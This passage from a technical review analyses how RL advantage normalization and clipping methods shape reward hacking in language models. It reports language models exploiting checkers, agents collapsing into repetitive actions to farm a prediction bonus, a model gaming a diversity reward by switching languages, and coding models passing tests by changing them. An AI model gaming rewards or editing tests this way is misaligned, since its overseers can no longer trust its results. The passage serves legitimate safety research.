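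SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached 66 percent, about the same as ordinary training, while BSPO, which keeps the policy close to answers like those in the reward model's training data, reached 78 percent. The researchers chose every method's settings by its win rate under the stronger reward model, which developers would not have in practice.

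SignCert-PO also depends on other safeguards, since training collapsed with or without it when the KL coefficient was 0.001. It did worse than ordinary training when the proxy reward model had been overfitted to 2.3 million preference pairs, with win rates of 43 to 56 percent, compared with 64 percent for ordinary training.

In a toy example with eight actions, SignCert-PO suppressed two exploits that had the largest advantages, because their representations were unusual. In the language models, the representations' distances from the average varied little, so the method mainly discounted answers with small advantages. A version that ignored distance and used only the size of the advantage reached a win rate of 54 percent, most of the improvement from 21 to 60 percent. Discounting small advantages is nearly the opposite of clipping, which reduces the largest ones. An exploit with a very high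 score would keep most of its weight unless its representation was also unusual.

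## Dividing by the group's spread: agents that collapsed on a small bonus

SignCert-PO discounts answers whose scores barely differ from the group's average. GRPO's standard normalization instead divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards, so the closer together the rewards are, the more it enlarges the differences between them.

### From rewards to advantages

GRPO samples a group of G answers to one prompt and gives answer i the advantage

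Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0, and a share p of the answers pass. The mean is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A pass gets an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), which simplifies to √((1 − p)/p), and a fail gets −√(p/(1 − p)). The table gives the values for a group of 16.

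| Passes in the group | Each pass, with division | Each pass, mean only | Each fail, with division | Each fail, mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.94 | −0.26 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.75 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.06 | −3.87 | −0.94 |

A lone pass gets a larger advantage than each of eight passes with or without the division, but the division raises the ratio between the two advantages from 1.9 to 3.9. The larger advantage speeds up learning if the lone pass is the model's first correct solution to a hard problem, but it reinforces an exploit just as strongly if the answer passed by fooling the checker. Exploits are especially likely to be the only passes on problems that the model cannot solve honestly.

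The division also changes how much each prompt counts. Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TRiMS*, a method for shortening a model's reasoning, note that the squared advantages in a group always add up to the group size, G. Without the division, in a group of 16, they add up to 0.94 if one attempt passes and 4 if eight pass. GRPO thus gives a problem the model almost never or almost always solves as much total weight, by this measure, as one it solves half the time. Only groups with equal rewards have no effect, because every advantage is zero.

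### Large outliers and small leads

Normalization limits every advantage in a group of G answers to at most √(G − 1), which an answer reaches when it earns a high reward and all the others earn the same lower one. Suppose eight rollouts of the same prompt earn four 1s, three 0s and a 10, and the 10 comes from an exploit. Dividing by the group's spread cuts the exploit's advantage from 8.25 to 2.62, and even a reward of 1,000 would raise it only to 2.65.

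This protects other prompts in the batch from the outlier, but not the other rollouts in its group. Their advantages shrink by the same factor as the exploit's, so the exploit keeps its share of the group's gradient. The exploit also raises the group's mean to 1.75, which gives an honest pass a negative advantage.

Dividing by the spread also enlarges small leads. If seven answers earn 1 and an exploit earns 1.01, the exploit's advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had earned 1,000. Rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example.

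The division also changes how fast an exploit spreads. Without it, as in the earlier example of a policy with one logit, the expected change per update is α · p · (1 − p) · Δ, where p is the exploit's probability and Δ its lead in reward. The spread of the rewards is Δ · √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it leaves

α · √(p(1 − p))

which does not contain Δ. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and groups large enough to estimate the spread accurately, the exploit goes from 5 to 95 percent in about 165 updates, however small its lead. With the mean alone, the 500 updates for a lead of 1 become 50,000 for a lead of 0.01.

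These figures assume plain gradient steps. Adam cancels a scale factor that all prompts share, so under Adam the division mainly shifts weight toward prompts whose rewards differ little.

### A bonus for predicting the next observation

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied a case where the small differences came from a bonus. The agents were Qwen3 language models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent earned a reward of 10 for completing its task within 50 steps and 0 otherwise. Most attempts fail early in training, so this reward gives little guidance. Developers often add a smaller reward for something the agent can achieve at every step.

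Here the agent earned the bonus by predicting what it would observe next, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it an accuracy score Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus at step t was

λ · (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

with λ = 0.1. It rewards an increase in accuracy and charges for a decrease. Over an episode, all terms except the first and last cancel, so the total cannot exceed 0.1, or 1 percent of the reward for completing a task.

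The study's title refers to a philosophical puzzle about theories in which minds try to minimize surprise. A mind that did only that should prefer to sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

### How the coefficient cancels

When every rollout in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them. Leaving aside a small penalty for invalid actions, they differ only in their bonuses. If sᵢ is the net change in prediction accuracy over rollout i, and s̄ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of these changes, the advantage is

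Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσₛ + ε) ≈ (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

The coefficient λ cancels as long as λσₛ is much larger than ε, which was one millionth in these experiments. Making the bonus smaller then has no effect on the update.

When every rollout in a group fails, the bonus alone determines the advantages. Suppose four failed rollouts earn bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and bonuses a tenth as large would give the same advantages. If the fourth rollout had completed the task, its reward would be 10.08 and its advantage 1.73. The three failures would all have advantages between −0.59 and −0.57, so the differences in their bonuses would have little effect.

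The software in the experiments enlarged the bonus even more than this example suggests. It treated each step as a separate sample and calculated the mean and spread over all the steps in a group, up to 200 values. The limit of 0.1 gave no protection, because individual bonuses keep fluctuating even though their sum over an episode stays small. A larger pool also allows larger advantages. If the standard deviation is calculated with n − 1 instead of n, as is common, the largest possible advantage among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four values and 14 for 200. In groups where every rollout failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

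The cancellation also held when Wang varied the coefficient λ tenfold. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the enlarged advantages reached 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and the agents ended with success rates of 1, 0 and 1 percent.

This comparison alone cannot show that the bonus caused the collapse, because the advantages would not have depended on λ either if the penalty for invalid actions had caused most of the spread. But agents trained with the same penalty and no bonus never collapsed.

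### Perfect predictions and no completed tasks

The 4-billion-parameter agent improved at first and was completing 34 percent of its tasks by training step 25. Its success rate began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. Over the last six evaluations it averaged 1 percent, while an agent trained without the bonus averaged 49.5 percent. By then its predictions were always right, and its episodes lasted the full 50 steps.

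Agents with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed, and their success fell to zero at steps 30 and 65. Larger groups did not prevent the collapse. With 4, 8 and 16 rollouts per group, success reached zero at steps 85, 135 and 80.

A replay of a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent shows how it made its surroundings predictable. It visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent of the same size, and repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time instead of 21 percent. It took invalid actions 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the healthy agent, so it looked better behaved by that measure.

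The collapse reinforced itself because, as the agent completed fewer tasks, more groups consisted entirely of failures, and the bonus determined more of the update. In the run with groups of eight, the share of all-failure groups rose from a little over half to 100 percent.

The total reward fell too, so this was not reward hacking in the usual sense. A collapsed agent can earn at most 0.1 per episode, while one that completes half its tasks earns about 5. Unlike in CoastRunners, the original reward was much higher for the intended behavior, but the normalization caused training to optimize for the bonus instead. Raising the reward for success would not have helped in groups with no successes.

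### Removing only the division

Wang then changed one setting, so that training subtracted the group's mean but no longer divided by the spread. The 4-billion-parameter agent, still trained with the bonus, averaged 51.6 percent over the last six evaluations, and its prediction accuracy stayed between 49 and 64 percent. An agent with the same normalization and no bonus reached 52.6 percent, so the bonus made little difference without the division.

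The change had to come before the collapse. When Wang resumed a collapsed run without the division, the enlarged advantages disappeared, but the agent still completed no tasks in any of the 11 evaluations over the next 50 steps. Every attempt failed and nearly every prediction was right, so there was almost nothing to learn from the rewards. Phasing out the bonus worked only if the phase-out finished while the agent was still in its early improvement, and doing so led to a success rate of 40.1 percent.

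Not every bonus caused a collapse under GRPO. One rewarded the agent for reporting confidence. The agent soon always did so, so the bonus stopped varying within groups and training continued normally. Another was random noise with the same variance as the prediction bonus. It lowered the success rate to 23.4 percent but not to zero, so enlarged noise can do serious damage even if the agent cannot exploit it.

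A complete collapse seems to require a bonus that keeps varying and that the agent can control, but these conditions are not sufficient. A bonus that rewarded only increases in prediction accuracy met both, and success fell to 28 percent rather than to zero. Wang suggests that a collapse may also require some useless behavior that maximizes the bonus, such as repeating one predictable action.

Wang repeated the experiment in WebShop, a simulated online store that gives partial credit for a purchase. The bonus lowered the success rate from 60.4 to 1 percent with a small catalog, and from 29.2 to 0.5 percent with a large one. With the small catalog, removing the division restored the success rate to 59.4 percent. A bonus can therefore dominate whenever the task rewards in a group are close together, even if they are not identical.

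All eleven runs that kept both this bonus and the unmodified division collapsed. But every run used the same model family, and the agents trained on a quarter of the usual amount of experience. Most of the other comparisons rest on single runs.

### Comparing the remedies

The next table compares several remedies for the 4-billion-parameter ALFWorld agent. The numbers are averages over the last six evaluations, each with 32 episodes, so differences of a few points mean little.

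| Method | Success with the bonus | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the group's spread (GRPO) | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| Subtracting the group's mean only | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| Normalizing over the whole batch (REINFORCE++) | 48.4% | 55.2% |
| GRPO, dropping groups where every rollout fails | 39.6% | – |
| Normalizing the bonus separately and capping it | 31.2% | – |

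Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts only the mean and also changes how the algorithm accounts for answer length. Subtracting only the mean keeps small differences small, but the model can learn slowly. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks with several algorithms. Dr. GRPO and GRPO had nearly the same peak success rates on three of them. On FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice and earns a reward only at the goal, Dr. GRPO peaked at 23.2 percent and GRPO at 70.9 percent. The change in length accounting may have contributed to this gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the spread.

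Normalizing over the batch still corrects for the scale of the rewards, but it does not enlarge the differences within one group just because they are small. If a tenth of the ALFWorld rollouts in a batch succeed, the spread of their rewards is about 3, so a gap of 0.06 between two bonuses becomes a gap of 0.02 in the advantages. This does not help if every rollout in the batch fails, because most of the spread then comes from the bonus again.

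Bian and colleagues used a mixed version that subtracts the group's mean and divides by the batch's spread. They cut off answers at 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, which left many groups of 16 with only a few passes. The maximum advantage was 3.75 when dividing by the group's spread and 1.88 when dividing by the batch's. A lone pass in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.75 if the group's standard deviation is calculated with n − 1.

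The change also made training more stable. When advantages were divided by the group's spread, the reward dropped sharply near step 280, and accuracy on a set of competition problems fell below 5 percent midway through training. With the batch's spread, accuracy stayed above 10 percent. Bian and colleagues think the large advantages quickly pushed probability ratios out of PPO's clipping range, so the clip discarded many of the samples whose advantages the division had enlarged.

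In pass/fail training, groups with equal rewards already have zero advantages, so dropping them mainly changes how the remaining samples are averaged. With a bonus, groups of failures do affect training, and dropping them prevented the ALFWorld collapse. But this discarded 23 to 77 percent of the samples at each step, and the agent did worse than with the mean-only method.

Wang and colleagues used a more general filter. They ranked prompts by the variance of their rewards and kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up a set share of the total variance, such as 90 percent. They reasoned that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus affect every prompt about equally, so these terms dominate the update when rewards barely differ. The filter raised PPO's average peak success rate over the four tasks from 67.6 to 74.5 percent. With GRPO, it helped on three tasks and lowered success on FrozenLake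 by 3 points.

A prompt can have high variance without being informative. When Wang and colleagues made the outcomes of moves in FrozenLake mostly random, the filter stopped helping, because the variance then came largely from luck. The filter would also favor a prompt on which an exploit succeeds half the time, since pass/fail rewards vary most at that rate.

Separate normalization worked worst among the methods that prevented the collapse. It kept the bonus's contribution to the advantage below 0.08, compared with 0.098 when only the mean was subtracted. But it enlarged even tiny differences in prediction accuracy to that size, whereas with only the mean subtracted, the contribution shrinks as the differences do. Capping a signal that has been enlarged this way can therefore still leave a steady push toward the wrong behavior.

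### The case for keeping the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the spread sets a suitable step size for each prompt. Training can take larger steps where the gradient changes slowly, and they proved that its rate of change is at most proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. Prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore allow larger steps, and the division makes the steps larger on those prompts.

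They also derived upper bounds on how far training is from a point where the gradient vanishes. GRPO's bound equals the bound for the same method without the division, multiplied by

C = 2.5 × the average spread

Dividing gives the better guarantee if the spread, averaged over all prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. If the model solved every prompt 10 percent of the time, the spread would be 0.3 and C would be 0.75. At 50 percent, the spread would be 0.5 and C would be 1.25, so dividing would give the worse guarantee.

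The proof assumes that each prompt has one correct answer, that the policy has a simple form and that prompts do not interfere with each other. It also uses exact gradients, so it leaves out the noise from sampling only a few answers. In experiments on mathematics problems, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle of training, when success rates varied widely between prompts. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the differences between normalization methods were not statistically significant.

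The division also helps in practice by keeping advantages at a similar size when developers change the reward or when success rates shift during training. Weng and colleagues removed the division and multiplied every advantage by 6 to keep the updates comparable in size. A fixed factor needs tuning, but it scales every group's advantages equally.

All of this works best when the differences within a group reflect the quality of the answers. In the ALFWorld groups where every attempt failed, the spread contained no information about the task.

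### Noisy scores

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the problem by splitting each reward into the answer's true quality and random noise. If the two are independent, the variance of the rewards is approximately

σ² ≈ Var(quality) + Var(noise)

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 in each of two groups. In the first, true quality has a standard deviation of 0.03, so the total spread is 0.05 and dividing by it multiplies everything by 20. The noise in the advantages then has a standard deviation of 0.8. In the second group, true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the noise after division has a standard deviation of only 0.13. The ratio of quality to noise within each group stays the same, but the division gives the noisy first group as much weight as the informative second group, which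 would otherwise count far more.

Li and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7 to 52.6 percent and its win rate on creative writing prompts from 61.1 to 68.1 percent. In mathematics, where a program gave reliable pass/fail rewards, the division made little difference.

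Weng and colleagues found a similar benefit with rewards from language-model judges. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the version without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak. They think the division is often reasonable for pass/fail rewards, but the size of the differences between their graded rewards carried information.

They also graded the same groups of 16 answers ten times to measure how unstable such scores can be. An answer's advantage changed sign 18.6 percent of the time, or 11.8 percent when programs also checked explicit requirements such as length. Changing the normalization cannot correct these errors, because dividing by a positive number never changes an advantage's sign.

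For the same reason, removing the division does not stop an exploit that reliably earns more than honest work. Li and colleagues omit the division from their standard training objective. When they rewarded mathematics answers for containing word sequences absent from the other answers in the group, the model learned to earn this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

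## Clipping the advantage itself: ACPO and earlier weight caps

Normalization rescales all the advantages in a group together. Developers can also set a maximum weight for each sample and either shrink or drop any weight above it.

### Exponential weights and a cap of 20

An early example comes from simulated robotics. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, trained agents to imitate their own past actions, with better actions counting for more. The method maximizes the average of

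w · log π(a), where w = exp(A / β)

The exponential comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, with the policy that collected the data as the reference model.

Modest differences in advantage become enormous differences in weight. Peng and colleagues set β to 0.05, so an advantage of 0.5 gives a weight of about 22,000. If the other 255 samples in a mini-batch had advantages of zero, and therefore weights of 1, that one sample would supply 99 percent of the total. Because such weights could make the gradients explode, the researchers limited them to 20:

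w = min( exp(A / β), 20 )

The sample's share then falls to 7 percent. Any advantage above 0.15 reaches the weight limit, so an action slightly better than usual gets the same weight as a much better one.

The cap applies to each use of a sample, and the algorithm uses each sample many times. Each iteration adds about 2,000 samples to a store of 50,000, then makes 1,000 policy updates, each on 256 random samples. Once the store is full, an average sample takes part in about 128 updates before newer samples replace it. An exploit at the cap would have a weight of 20 in each of those updates.

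The method reached higher final scores than PPO on all six standard tasks. Peng and colleagues tested several components by removing them, but they did not remove the weight cap, so its contribution is unknown.

### Advantage Clipped Policy Optimization

PPO limits the probability ratio, but a sample's weight is the ratio times the advantage. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, therefore limit the product. Their method, Advantage Clipped Policy Optimization (ACPO), replaces PPO's objective with

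clip( r · A, −α, α )

where r is the ratio, A the advantage and α a threshold. Despite its name, the method masks samples instead of capping them. The objective is constant outside the range, so its gradient there is zero. Inside the range, a sample has its full weight of r · A.

Unlike PPO's clip, this one can act at the first step on a batch, because an advantage above α is enough to trigger it. Its limit on the ratio also depends on the advantage, so a token with advantage A stays in the update until its ratio exceeds α/A.

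| Advantage | PPO masks above a ratio of | ACPO with α = 3 masks above a ratio of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 2.65 | 1.2 | 1.13 |
| 3.87 | 1.2 | 0.78 |

ACPO limits updates more tightly than PPO when advantages are extreme, and much more loosely when they are ordinary. If the training steps were large enough, the probability of a regularly rewarded exploit with an advantage of 1 could triple within one batch under ACPO, while PPO would limit the increase to about 20 percent.

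To choose the range, Huang and colleagues tracked r · A on prompts of different difficulty. A few tokens had large positive values on prompts the model solved at most 30 percent of the time, and a few had large negative values on prompts it solved at least 70 percent of the time. Values were more moderate on prompts in between. Since earlier studies had found that models learn most from prompts of medium difficulty, they chose a symmetric range that cuts off both tails.

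They set α to 3 for PPO, 3 for GRPO with groups of eight answers, and 2 for GRPO with groups of four. Normalization limits advantages to 2.65 in a group of eight and 1.73 in a group of four, so in the GRPO runs the mask could act only on tokens whose ratio was above 1.

### Masking and capping the same sample

Suppose only one answer in a group of 16 passes, which gives it an advantage of 3.87, and one of its tokens has a ratio of 1.1. PPO gives the token a weight equal to the full product, 4.26, because the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. With an illustrative threshold of 2 on the product, masking discards the token, while capping keeps it at a weight of 2. The table shows other ratios for the same advantage.

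| Ratio | PPO | Masking at 2 | Capping at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 1.0 | 3.87 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 4.26 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Masking sets weights beyond the threshold to zero, so a small change in advantage can remove an answer from the update. With a threshold of 2 and a ratio of 1.1, an advantage of 1.8 gives a weight of 1.98, but an advantage of 1.9 gives a weight of 0. At the first step, the same threshold would discard the passing answers to any problem with three or fewer passes in 16, and the failing answers to any problem with three or fewer failures. Capping would keep all of these answers, but it would give the only pass on a problem about the same weight as each of three passes.

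Capping also limits only how much a sample can change the policy in one step, not over repeated steps on the same batch, because it never drops a token entirely. At a ratio of 1.3, PPO and the mask have both dropped the token, while the cap still raises its probability with a weight of 2.

### A smaller second moment

ACPO's main theoretical result concerns the second moment of the gradient, which is the average of its squared length. Huang and colleagues proved that

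E‖G_ACPO‖² ≤ E‖G_PPO‖²

where G is a sample's gradient after masking. They assume that both methods keep the same share of samples, and that the average squared length of ∇ log π is the same for every ratio and advantage.

ACPO has the smallest second moment of any rule that keeps the same share of samples and chooses them by ratio and advantage. This follows because ACPO keeps exactly the samples whose squared weight is at most α². A rule that keeps equally many samples but chooses different ones must replace some of these with samples of larger weight.

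The second assumption is doubtful for language models. Yang and colleagues showed that the gradient shrinks as a token becomes more likely, and unlikely tokens also have the most variable ratios. A smaller second moment does not guarantee a better update either, since discarding every sample would reduce the second moment to zero. Huang and colleagues can conclude that ACPO also has less variance only if the average gradient has the same length under both methods, and dropping the largest weights tends to change that average.

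### From gradient clipping to ACPO

The paper also derives ACPO from gradient-norm clipping, by way of policy mirror descent. This idealized algorithm computes the new policy exactly in every situation:

π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) · exp( η · A(a) )

Here η is the step size. The vector A of advantages for all possible actions takes the place of the gradient. If its norm ‖A‖ exceeds α, clipping multiplies every advantage by α/‖A‖.

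Unlike mirror descent with gradient clipping, ACPO clips each action's advantage separately, works with sampled actions and their probability ratios, takes several gradient steps per batch and drops the KL penalty that mirror descent implies. Clipping the advantages separately matters most. Suppose three actions have advantages of 4, 1 and −1, and the clipping limit α is 2. If gradient clipping measures the length of this list by its largest absolute value, it scales the advantages to 2, 0.5 and −0.5, so the best action still gets the strongest push. At a ratio of 1, ACPO's weights are 0, 1 and −1, so the best action gets no direct push.

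Huang and colleagues proved that clipped mirror descent converges. After N updates, its shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to 1/N, and the shortfall shrinks exponentially if the objective includes a suitable regularizer. The proof assumes exact advantages, covers the version that rescales the whole list, and does not extend to ACPO. As in the earlier convergence results, the best policy is the one with the highest proxy reward, and that policy may be hacking the reward.

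### Results on mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues trained four Qwen models on about 17,400 mathematics problems and used a program to check the answers. They tested the models on MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and 230 problems from recent competitions. The table shows each method's best accuracy during training, weighted by the number of problems in each benchmark.

| Model | PPO | PPO with ACPO | GRPO | GRPO with ACPO |
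|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.4% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.3% | 59.7% | 60.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.4% |

ACPO improved accuracy by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points over PPO and by 0.6 to 1.5 over GRPO. It reached PPO's best accuracy in 6.25 times fewer steps on average, and GRPO's in 1.7 times fewer. PPO with ACPO came close to GRPO, or slightly beat it, while sampling one answer per prompt instead of four or eight.

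ACPO's gains over PPO partly reflect how poorly PPO trained. At the original learning rate, PPO never exceeded its starting accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers tried five learning rates to find one at which its accuracy would not keep declining, and even then PPO improved little. ACPO's smaller gains over GRPO are probably a better measure of how much it helps.

The experiments also changed two things at once, because ACPO removes PPO's ratio clip and adds its own limit. In the GRPO runs, the new mask could affect only tokens with large advantages and raised ratios, so much of the gain may have come from keeping ordinary tokens that the ratio clip would have dropped. A run with neither limit, or one with capping instead of masking, would help separate these effects.

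The tests measured accuracy, training speed and entropy, but not reward hacking. A mathematics checker that compares final answers gives a model fewer ways to cheat than a learned reward model does.

### Caps on the ratio

Other methods keep the samples that PPO's clip drops. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax on a 456-billion-parameter model, describes early experiments in which GRPO failed to teach the model long chains of reasoning. The report attributes this to the clip, which dropped rare tokens such as "Wait" and "Recheck" that often begin a change of direction. The probabilities of these tokens rose quickly after the first update on a batch, so the clip excluded them from later updates on that batch. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch and found that a wider clipping range helped less in this setting.

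MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, gives each token the weight

min( r, 1 + ε ) · A

and treats this weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, so every token contributes. On the AIME 2024 competition, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with CISPO matched *DAPO* in half as many steps. The company still used the method for its next series of models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

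*Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, introduces a similar method called GPPO. It also holds the weight at the threshold wherever PPO would set it to zero, but leaves other weights as they are in PPO. The table compares the methods for thresholds of 0.8 and 1.2. It follows MiniMax in setting no lower bound for CISPO.

| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | CISPO | GPPO |
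|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 0 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

Unlike PPO and GPPO, CISPO limits the weight of a badly scored token whose probability has risen sharply. If a failed rollout shares its opening tokens with a successful exploit, CISPO therefore discourages those tokens less. GPPO pushes harder against tokens that are already becoming less likely. In Su and colleagues' runs, all three methods trained stably, and GPPO did better on mathematics and programming tests than CISPO and than GRPO with a wider clipping range.

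Su and colleagues mention reward hacking only when discussing another part of their method, an extra loss that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. They believe this loss reduces hacking, but they measured only its effect on accuracy, which rose from 78.1 to 79.4 percent on AIME 2024. If an exploit makes a wrong answer count as correct, the model will imitate that answer too. They took a more direct precaution by removing programming problems with fewer than 16 tests, because wrong programs pass more easily when there are few tests.

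Truncated importance sampling caps a different ratio. Developers often generate rollouts with one program and train with another. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the parameters are identical, so the samples come from a slightly different policy even before the first training step. Their correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability in the rollout program, capped at a maximum. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this stabilizes training even when the rollout program stores the model at much lower precision.

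*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a masking counterpart to this method, masked importance sampling, which discards updates with extreme ratios. The mask can apply to single tokens or to whole answers. In the whole-answer version that *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) tested, a discarded answer still counts in the average, so the remaining answers do not gain weight.

Lambert explains that capping the ratio reduces variance and adds a small bias, while keeping every token's gradient. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) argues that such corrections only suppress samples the model has already generated, and may discard useful ones.

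A single cap also sets the same limit for likely and unlikely tokens, although their ratios vary by very different amounts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead caps the change in a token's odds, p/(1 − p). If the odds can at most double, a token with probability 0.01 can have a ratio of up to 1.98, while a token with probability 0.9 can only reach 1.05. This version had the highest average accuracy among the methods compared on three models.

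All these caps limit the ratio, not the advantage. In the example with an advantage of 3.87 and a ratio of 1.1, CISPO and GPPO with a threshold of 1.2 would both give the token its full weight of 4.26. They are useful when training reuses old samples, but they do not limit the effect of an outlier reward.

### Keeping wrong answers from earning positive advantages

An advantage can also have the wrong sign, and limiting its size does not correct that. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, when they trained models to reason more briefly. An answer earned 1 if correct, 0 if wrong and −1 if it exceeded the maximum length. Correct answers also lost some reward for being longer than the group's other correct answers, and gained some for being shorter.

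Suppose three of eight answers are wrong and five are too long. The mean reward is −0.625, so after normalization each wrong answer has an advantage of +1.29, and training reinforces it. The opposite error occurs when all eight answers are correct, because their rewards differ only by the length adjustment, which normalization enlarges. An answer two standard deviations longer than average loses 0.32 of its reward, but its advantage is −2.

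The remedy is a clip that depends on the grader's verdict. If A′ is the original advantage, then

A = max( A′, smallest positive A′ in the group ) for a correct answer

A = min( A′, 0 ) for a wrong answer

The wrong answers in the first group now have an advantage of 0, and the long answer in the second has a small positive one. Tan and colleagues attribute a loss of accuracy in preliminary runs to the reversed signs. After training with the clip and their other changes, a 7-billion-parameter model gave answers 39 percent shorter than before. Its average accuracy was 71.1 percent, compared with 69.3 percent before training and 71.3 percent with ordinary GRPO.

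The clip prevents a secondary reward from overriding the main one, a problem that also occurred in the ALFWorld agents' all-failure groups. But it doesn't correct errors in the main reward. Tan and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model as the grader, and if an exploit led it to mark a bad answer correct, the clip would guarantee that answer a positive advantage. For example, a length penalty could no longer discourage an exploit that worked by padding.

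### A rare solution and a rare exploit

Suppose a model produces one passing answer in 16 on each of two programming problems. One is the model's first correct solution, and the other is a wrong program that exploits a gap in the tests. Both answers get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 3.87, and both have a ratio of 1 at the first step, so any rule that uses only the ratio and the advantage must treat them the same. With a threshold of 2, both get a weight of 0 under masking and 2 under capping.

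Such rules can still affect how quickly either behavior spreads. Suppose one logit controls whether the policy passes or fails, and each group has 16 answers with normalized pass/fail rewards. The table shows the expected change in the logit at the first step, as a percentage of the change without a limit.

| Probability of passing | Capping at 2 | Masking at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 7% |
| 25% | 96% | 75% |
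| 50% | almost 100% | 99% |

Masking slows the spread of a behavior with a probability of 5 percent by a factor of about 15. The remaining increase comes mostly from the failures in the group, whose negative advantages make everything else more likely. Masking has less effect as the behavior spreads, because each pass gets a smaller advantage when the group contains more of them. Once the policy passes half the time, the limit has almost no effect.

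The same figures apply whether a pass is genuine or an exploit. A developer who suspects that most rare successes are exploits might accept slower learning on hard problems to delay the learning of exploits. If most rare successes are genuine, masking discards much of what the model could learn from its hardest problems, which CISPO and GPPO were designed to avoid.

A limit on size can isolate an exploit that scores far above what any honest solution can. In the earlier group, with four rewards of 1, three of 0 and a 10 from an exploit, masking advantages above 2 would remove the exploit if training subtracted only the mean. But the honest passes would keep their advantages of −0.75, so training would still discourage them. Capping rewards at 1 before computing the mean would raise those advantages to +0.375, but the exploit would get the same advantage.

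The advantage doesn't show how an answer earned its reward, so a training method needs separate evidence of cheating before it can reinforce the honest passes while discouraging the exploit.

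## Coding tasks with exploitable tests: discounting suspected cheating

Programming tasks often provide evidence of cheating. The model gets a reward if its code passes all the tests, but it can sometimes pass them without solving the problem, for example by changing the tests. Researchers can set up tasks where they know exactly which rollouts cheated, but developers usually have to rely on a detector that makes mistakes.

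When a detector flags a rollout, training can lower its reward, drop it from the update, or let it change only some of the model's parameters. Lowering the reward can turn a positive advantage negative, whereas limits based on size alone can only weaken the reinforcement.

### A shortcut score from the model's activations

SignCert-PO looked for unreliable advantages in the reward model. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for signs of cheating in the model that was being trained. Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. One sentence in each pair described an illegitimate shortcut, and the other described doing the job properly in similar words. They ran 60 of the pairs through the model and averaged the differences in activations:

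d = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

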